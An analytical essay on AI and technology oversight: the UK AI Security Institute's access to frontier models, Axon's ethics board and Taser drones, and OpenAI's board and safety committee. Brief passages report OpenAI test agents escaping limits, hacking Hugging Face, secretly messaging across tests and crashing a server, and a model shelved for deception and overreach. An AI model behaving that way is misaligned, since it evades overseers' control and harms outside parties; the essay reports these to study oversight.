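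By then the institute had lost its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's government abolished in 2026. By early September Narayan held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute kept working, but on 30 November its web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described it as part of the old department.

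The institute has now survived the 2024 change of government, a change of remit and the end of its parent department. That is a better record than the centre's. The lack of a statute may even have helped, because ministers could move the institute without amending a law, but it also means they could close it without repealing one. So far its protection has been political, because successive prime ministers have wanted it and it mostly embarrasses foreign companies rather than British departments.

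### Six weeks of uncertain access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use its Mythos models for cybersecurity. The UK institute had not tested the model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit it, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

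Because the release was restricted, this was less dangerous than releasing an untested chatbot to the public. But British testers had good reason to want to see Mythos 5.1. It has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, and concern about its predecessor's hacking abilities had contributed to the American export controls in June. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

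A likely explanation emerged three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked for American agencies to test new models first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

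That defence is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Anthropic's models. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested, or perhaps American agencies had previously finished early enough for British testers to go next. British testers can go second and still influence a release if the company waits for them, but their tests come too late if it releases the model as soon as the Americans have finished.

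On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, allowing American developers to give Britain early access again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, partly credited a recent AI summit that King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives.

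The next day Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access and that its scientists were already evaluating the latest generation of models. But Anthropic and OpenAI had released their September models almost three weeks earlier, so any tests of those models in October came after release. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan reports that Narayan was nonetheless "very confident" of testing the next models.

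The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is probably too short. That figure matches the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. The institute's access was in doubt for almost six weeks, from the release of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement.

Access seems to have resumed. In a written answer on 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that the institute "continues to test" the world's most capable models before their deployment. He did not name any models, so outsiders cannot check whether the institute gets access to all of them or for how long.

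### MPs ask for a regulator that can stop a model

Meanwhile, Parliament was losing patience with voluntary arrangements. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. She asked what rules existed for reporting such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later a committee of MPs and peers called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

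The most detailed proposals came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November. It had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute appeared at the same hearing, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records.

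The committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The last of these is the hardest to fix through voluntary cooperation, because the institute could test a model thoroughly and conclude that it was unsafe, yet be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

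MPs therefore wanted a regulator, separate from the institute, with power to halt a model. Several of the ten gaps that their report identifies would need new law to fill:

- a right of access to models;
- mandatory reporting of incidents;
- controls on how companies train AI and use it internally before release;
- power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- protection for whistleblowers.

Keeping the regulator separate makes sense because engineers at an AI company will probably speak more freely to researchers than to an official who can block their product. But a regulator would need the institute's findings to justify a decision, and companies would know that, so the separation could not be complete.

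The committee cannot make the government do any of this. Ministers normally answer a select committee's report within two months, so their answer would be due by mid-January 2027.

### A warning to the prime minister and a redacted report

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors warn that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they call themselves "highly uncertain" about this. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant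 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, whereas the Trump administration had reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing on leading models. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The government said its Budget had committed another £500 million to AI testing and cyber defence, though *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not give the institute's share.

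The letter clearly got attention, but it is difficult to say how much it changed. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote. He told MPs that both those conversations and the institute had prompted his intervention. He also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they could decline it, and his announcement gave the institute no new right to examine anything.

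Within days Parliament had a new example of information it could not see. METR, an American nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents for the study but had parts of the published report redacted. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked for the full version.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research.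 White broadly accepted those findings and conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

The reason has some merit, because if the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem that worries the committee. But it is a much weaker argument against showing the pages to a few MPs in confidence. Byrne (2026) made that point the same day, in his reply under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A select committee can formally order people to produce papers, but Parliament has little practical means of punishing a refusal, especially by a company based in San Francisco.

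Anthropic invited METR to see the material but decided not to show it to MPs, and no law yet requires it to do so. White's letter also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive wants AI safety legislation, and the company's refusal is consistent with sincerely wanting such a law.

### Would a legal right of access have helped?

Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors in 1833. Four inspectors covered thousands of mills. Narayan rightly concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them, but the 1833 act also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter mills. The institute has far more staff but no such right, so it still needs to be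 invited in.

There are good arguments for keeping access voluntary. It let Britain start testing within months of the Bletchley summit, whereas a bill would have taken far longer and might have described models that were obsolete by the time it passed. A willing company can also offer more than a statute would probably require, such as early versions of a model and time with the engineers who built it. If the law sets a minimum, a company's lawyers may advise it to provide no more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could depend less on access by doing more research and supporting Britain's market in independent AI testing, although ministers would not learn from either what the next model can do.

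Britain's legal reach is also limited. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by releasing its models there late or not at all. Such a rule would also not cover models used only inside a company's own laboratory, which is where AI that speeds up AI research would be used. No regulator can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

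The weakness of the voluntary approach is that a company is most likely to withhold a model when it is unusually powerful, when a rival might learn something from it, or when a more important government objects. Those are often the models that most need testing. The institute also relies on companies for future access, which gives it a reason to soften its public criticism of them. Its published findings do not suggest that it has done so, but outsiders would struggle to notice a criticism it left out.

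A British law would not have bound the White House in September 2026, but it would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal duty to weigh against the White House's request. They could have told Washington that they had no choice. They might have sided with Washington anyway, since it can do them more harm, as the June export controls showed, but they would have had to break the law to do it. Narayan would also have had more to bargain with than persuasion and the institute's goodwill.

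The case for a legal right of access is therefore stronger than the case against it, although the right would not settle every dispute. It would help most with models on sale in Britain and least with foreign laboratories' internal research. The institute could keep its current informal arrangements for everything beyond the legal minimum. Companies would probably share somewhat less freely once the law was in force, but the institute would know which models it was certain to see.

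## Axon's ethics board and the drone that it voted against

Axon makes Tasers and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. Like the UK institute, its ethics board could examine only what a company agreed to show it, but Axon had put its promises in writing. It mostly kept them for the four years before the dispute over Taser drones.

### What Axon promised to show the board

When the board first met, on 26 April 2018, Axon (2018) named eight members, including a sheriff, a police chief, a privacy specialist and a researcher from Oxford. A year later there were 11, according to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon picked the first members, and the board approved the later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in total. Axon also paid $20,000 to the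 Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University that staffed the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member and became the board's chair.

Axon made six written commitments. The first was to give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons whenever Axon was considering a new AI application or police technology with substantial ethical risks. Axon also promised to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how it protected people's privacy. Employees could take their worries to a board member who acted as an ombudsperson.

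In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but not products that Axon was still developing or had abandoned. The arrangement seems to have worked, since the Axon AI Ethics Board reported in 2019 that Axon had provided all the information the board asked for. The board was therefore operational, although Axon had set it up to advise and "not to formally approve particular products".

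Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, who were among the people it most wanted on the board, but most declined, some of them uneasy about the non-disclosure agreements. On the day of the board's first meeting, about 40 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, sent it an open letter asking it to rule out live face recognition on body cameras altogether and to give a central role to people from heavily policed communities.

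### The advice on face recognition

The board came close to the first of those demands. In June 2019 it concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use" on body cameras. A camera on a moving officer often captures faces at bad angles and in poor light, and the software made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database.

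Axon accepted the board's recommendation the same day. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the technology "raises serious ethical concerns" (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019). He also acknowledged that without the board, Axon might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. Most oversight bodies have weaker evidence of influence than this dated recommendation, the company's public acceptance of it and the chief executive's credit to the board.

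However, Axon gave up fairly little with this concession. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and body-camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through an officer's shift. The board probably prevented a future product rather than stopping a current one.

Some of the board's other advice affected existing products. Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a number-plate reader for police cars, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Axon also withdrew a tool for sending social media posts to the police as evidence. The members stayed on other occasions when Axon rejected their advice.

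### A year spent on one narrow use

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the board, with Axon's agreement, considered only the use it found most persuasive, a confrontation with an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. Tasers then reached at most 25 feet, so officers in this position often used their guns. A drone could carry the Taser closer and might save the person's life.

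The board first designed a trial with all the safeguards it wanted, then voted on whether even that trial should go ahead. In the trial, a human would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. The public would be able to see video of each incident, and local legislators would have to authorise the drones before the police could use them.

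Axon also agreed to pay for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The results were mixed. After Chicago officers received Tasers, they used force 10% more often overall and did not use their guns less, though incidents fell once Axon changed its training materials.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. The four members in favour argued that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and that the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight against accepted that the drones might save lives, but doubted that police agencies would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and the law often shields officers from liability. Some officers who lose their jobs for misconduct find work at another agency.

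The majority's argument was stronger against general sales than against the trial, since Axon could have chosen a few well-run police forces for the trial. But a successful trial would have made general sales much harder to resist, and competitors might have copied the drone without the safeguards.

### Uvalde, the announcement and nine resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, with a working prototype due in 2023 and a full system in 2024. A remote operator would use drones kept inside schools and other buildings to disable an attacker in less than 60 seconds.

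Smith argued that "the only viable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun", and that a remotely operated, non-lethal drone would be safer. In its announcement, Axon acknowledged that most of the board had advised against proceeding, and said it had asked the board to look again because of the shootings. In an interview reported in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith denied that he was exploiting the tragedy. He thought the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

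The board had been writing a report to explain its vote. Axon told members about the new plan shortly before announcing it, and they objected strongly. "I begged Rick not to go public", Friedman told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

On Sunday 5 June a board member, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith then announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to UAS Vision, a news site about drones. The nine published their reasons the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). (Press accounts disagree about the size of the board, but an 8–4 vote implies at least 12 members, and the former members give that number.)

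They objected that the plan relied on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years, and they saw "no realistic chance" that it would solve the problem of mass shootings. Friedman and colleagues later added practical objections, including that attackers often wear body armour and that a drone cannot open doors. The complaint most relevant to the board's future was that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult.

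The former board members were right to say that Axon broke its promise to consult them. Axon could argue that it had promised to do so before launching a risky product, and that in June 2022 it had only announced one, but its first commitment applied from the moment it was considering a new technology. The members had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated it, so telling them just before the announcement was notice rather than consultation. They had no way to enforce the promise through a contract or the law.

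### What the members gained by leaving

After deliberating for a year, the board voted against the drone by two to one. Within three weeks, Axon announced a more ambitious version of it. The company paused the project only after nine board members said they were leaving, and then it did so almost immediately.

The members who resigned had help from public protest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked people who had protested on social media as well as the board (EFF (2022)). One of its lawyers was among the nine who resigned, so it had no reason to play down the resignations. The protests and resignations probably reinforced each other, because people who already opposed armed drones in schools could now point out that Axon's own advisers agreed with them.

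Nine members resigned, but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned must have supported it. This made it harder for Axon to dismiss the nine as opponents of police drones, and suggests that they resigned as much over how Axon had treated the board as over the drone itself.

Leaving also let the nine explain their reasoning publicly. Their non-disclosure agreements still covered whatever Axon had kept private, but Axon's announcement had made the drone public. In January 2023 they published the arguments for and against the trial, along with their full list of safeguards. If Axon had kept working on the drone without announcing it, the former members could have said much less.

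But members can resign only once. Afterwards they have no right to see unreleased products, and the company can restart a project when the public has lost interest. Axon's board disbanded soon after the nine left, so Axon's employees also lost their outside ombudsperson. Members can threaten to resign more than once, but the threat weakens if they make it often and stay. Resigning works only if the company values the members' reputations. It probably helped that Axon sells to public agencies, which may have to defend their purchases to voters. Google's 2019 council also lost a member within days, and Google closed it.

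Resigning was probably the better choice by then. Axon had just ignored both the board members' vote and their pleas, and it could have cited their continued presence as a sign of ethical review. There was still a reasonable case for staying, since Axon had asked the board to reconsider, and members who stayed might have seen the designs for the school drones and argued for changes. The resignations also meant that nobody outside Axon would have the same access when it returned to face recognition.

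### The council that replaced the board

On 1 September 2022, Axon (2022) announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which merged the ethics board with a community group that the company had set up the year before. Axon called the council independent but put one of its own vice presidents, Regina Holloway, in charge.

The new council answered one of the criticisms in the 2018 open letter better than the old board had. Its members have included people who had been in prison and a mother whose son was shot dead. Such members may well notice harms that a panel of professors and police chiefs would miss.

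The council's remit, however, is narrower than that of the old board, whose first commitment covered any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says that the council advises on "a limited number of early stage products per year", so Axon can decide not to consult it on a controversial product without breaking a promise. In September 2023 The Markup found neither public reports from the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website, and references to the old board had disappeared. Axon would not let reporters interview the council's members.

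Axon has since published annual reports that cover the council's work, and in May 2025 it still described seeking the council's feedback (Axon, 2025). None of these documents shows that the council has changed a decision Axon cared about, whereas the old board changed several.

### Armed drones and face recognition return

The pause on Taser drones did not last. In April 2023 Axon described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as an early concept it wanted to explore, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had already built a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A foundation that owned Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council either. Axon replied that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police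 shootings it had analysed, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

By September 2023 Axon still had no Taser drone for sale, although in 2022 it had promised a prototype for that year. The resignations and the difficulty of building the drone may have contributed to the delay. Axon had not accepted the board's view that it should not develop one.

Face recognition returned on 3 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with up to 50 officers. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described the trial as the first of its kind with Axon's cameras. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had marked as violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk, and another 724 who had warrants for serious crimes. Officers would not learn of a match during their shift, because staff would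 review the results later at the station. The trial was due to run only in daylight and to finish at the end of the month, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, presented the trial as consistent with the 2019 decision, which he summarised as "not yet". He has a point, because the board had said it would return to the question if the technology improved. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, and said face recognition had become much more accurate. Keeping the results from officers on patrol also made it less likely that a false match would lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous, which had been one of the board's worries.

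But the board had attached conditions. It wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, evidence of a real benefit, and an open democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Axon would not name the company that supplied the face-matching software.

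The public had little chance to debate the trial. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on 2 December, the day police announced the trial, and her office warned that it might not finish its review before the trial ended. According to Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, police said they did not legally need her feedback at this stage, but she disagreed.

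Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and said that the police should not make such a decision alone, and "certainly" not their suppliers. In 2019 he could have asked Axon's engineers detailed questions and, according to the board, expected answers, but by 2025 he had to ask through a reporter and Axon had no obligation to reply.

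## OpenAI: a board with legal power and a committee that can delay releases

Axon's advisers could vote against a product and then resign, but they could not overrule the company. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had the power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on 17 November 2023. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

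### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit's board would control the company, whose main legal duty was to advance the aims of OpenAI's charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the company's operating agreement, under which the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

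Investors accepted a cap on their profits and got no control. Microsoft first invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion in total by 2024, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out. At least on paper, OpenAI's board already had the protection from Microsoft's control that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking from Google.

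### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) recounts that they also removed Brockman as chairman and that he quit as president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

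Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to reinstate Altman. The talks broke down on Sunday night, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed the letter, three days after voting to remove Altman.

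Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an outside investigation.

### What the board lacked

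The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation and reported in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI published a summary but not the report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions.

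The board therefore clearly had legal power. Its most obvious weakness was that it lacked a workforce willing to carry on without Altman. Employees had signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, but the agreements could not stop them from resigning. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, depended on OpenAI remaining intact.

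Microsoft made the employees' threat credible because it could immediately offer them salaries and enormous computing power. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for money and data centres, and the directors had no other backer ready. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had openly backed Altman after the dismissal.

The directors could still have refused to give in. Staff claimed in their letter that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". A charity's directors may well have to close a business that endangers the public. But if the board had held out, the same researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

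The board had also lacked reliable information. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that its members had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors also questioned his honesty in court that year, during the trial of Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

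The board was partly responsible for its own weakness. WilmerHale found that it had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Toner said Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the directors if he had known their plan. That is plausible, but secrecy left them with no long-term successor and no public case for the dismissal. Employees had to choose between the board and a chief executive they knew, and the board would not tell them what he had done.

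In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team reportedly never got that much. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team was not an oversight body, but its experience is further evidence that management controlled the company's resources. If management could leave a public promise to its own researchers unmet, a part-time board would have struggled to get computing power for its own tests.

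Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They were hardly neutral, having lost a fight over OpenAI's governance, but they had held more formal power over an AI company than almost any other overseers.

### Skipping the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at the Musk trial that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

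Murati described a separate problem, testifying that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Even if the model eventually went through review, a safety check is weak when an executive can waive it by citing legal advice that nobody has seen.

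### A committee that started with Altman on it

In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. Four directors, including Altman, led it, and five of the company's technical and policy staff also sat on it (OpenAI, 2024). Most members therefore worked for the company whose safety they were assessing, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

The committee became much more independent that September, when Altman and the other employees left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests for major models. OpenAI said the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were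 addressed. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that arise when so many people use AI, as well as threats to humanity's existence.

### What two attorneys general made OpenAI promise

By then OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI converted, according to the Fletcher School. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have created an ordinary for-profit company and a separate charity with no stated role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain.

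The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new company, a public benefit corporation. The review lasted just over a year and ended in October 2025.

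The terms most relevant to oversight appear in Delaware's statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| What OpenAI agreed to | Where the protection is weak |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns | OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues |
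| The committee stays within the nonprofit and can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | The contract that gives it an approval right over the company is not public |
| The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and gets the information that its directors get | If executives do not tell the directors about a problem, the chair has no right to hear about it either |
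| The company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disputes | The agreement sets no minimum for the committee |
| The nonprofit must warn California before any material change to the committee's authority | A warning is not a veto |

These commitments are much stronger than Axon's promise to consult its board. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". The nonprofit can also appoint all the company's directors, while Anthropic's trust can appoint only a majority.

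Before the restructuring, OpenAI had promised that its mission would take precedence over profit in everything it did, whereas the new rule that directors must ignore investors' returns covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". But the attorneys general preserved far more than OpenAI first offered, including the committee's place in the nonprofit.

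The nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors, although they are separate on paper. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

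### Has the committee delayed anything?

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said OpenAI had not pushed back.

The committee has therefore delayed releases, and Weissman's criticism is no longer quite right. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. His testimony also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against a claim that it had abandoned its mission. Management's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the delays did the company little harm.

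Other delays are better known, but it is harder to connect them to the committee:

- In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released its open-weight models the following month. This could be one of Kolter's two cases, but nothing confirms it.
- In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its tests of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch describes stronger protections but does not mention the committee.
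- On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The September decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but it doesn't show that the committee forced it to. Jain explained the decision by describing the model's behaviour and didn't say who made it. Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition left a clearer record, even though Axon's board had far less power.

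### Problems that arise before a release

A committee that focuses on releases can miss what a model does before release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Not For Private Gain recounts several warnings. Staff noticed in May that agents from supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later.

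The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have intervened if it had known. It is unclear whether anyone told its members before the attack. Afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a technical report in August.

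The committee would benefit more from its own staff than from another legal power. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that anyone worked full-time to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the roles it has announced are mostly in grant-making and general operations. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". It is odd to describe the company that way when the nonprofit's committee exists to check its safety work. Two or three engineers who had access to incident logs and reported to Kolter rather than to management might have noticed the warnings in May and June.

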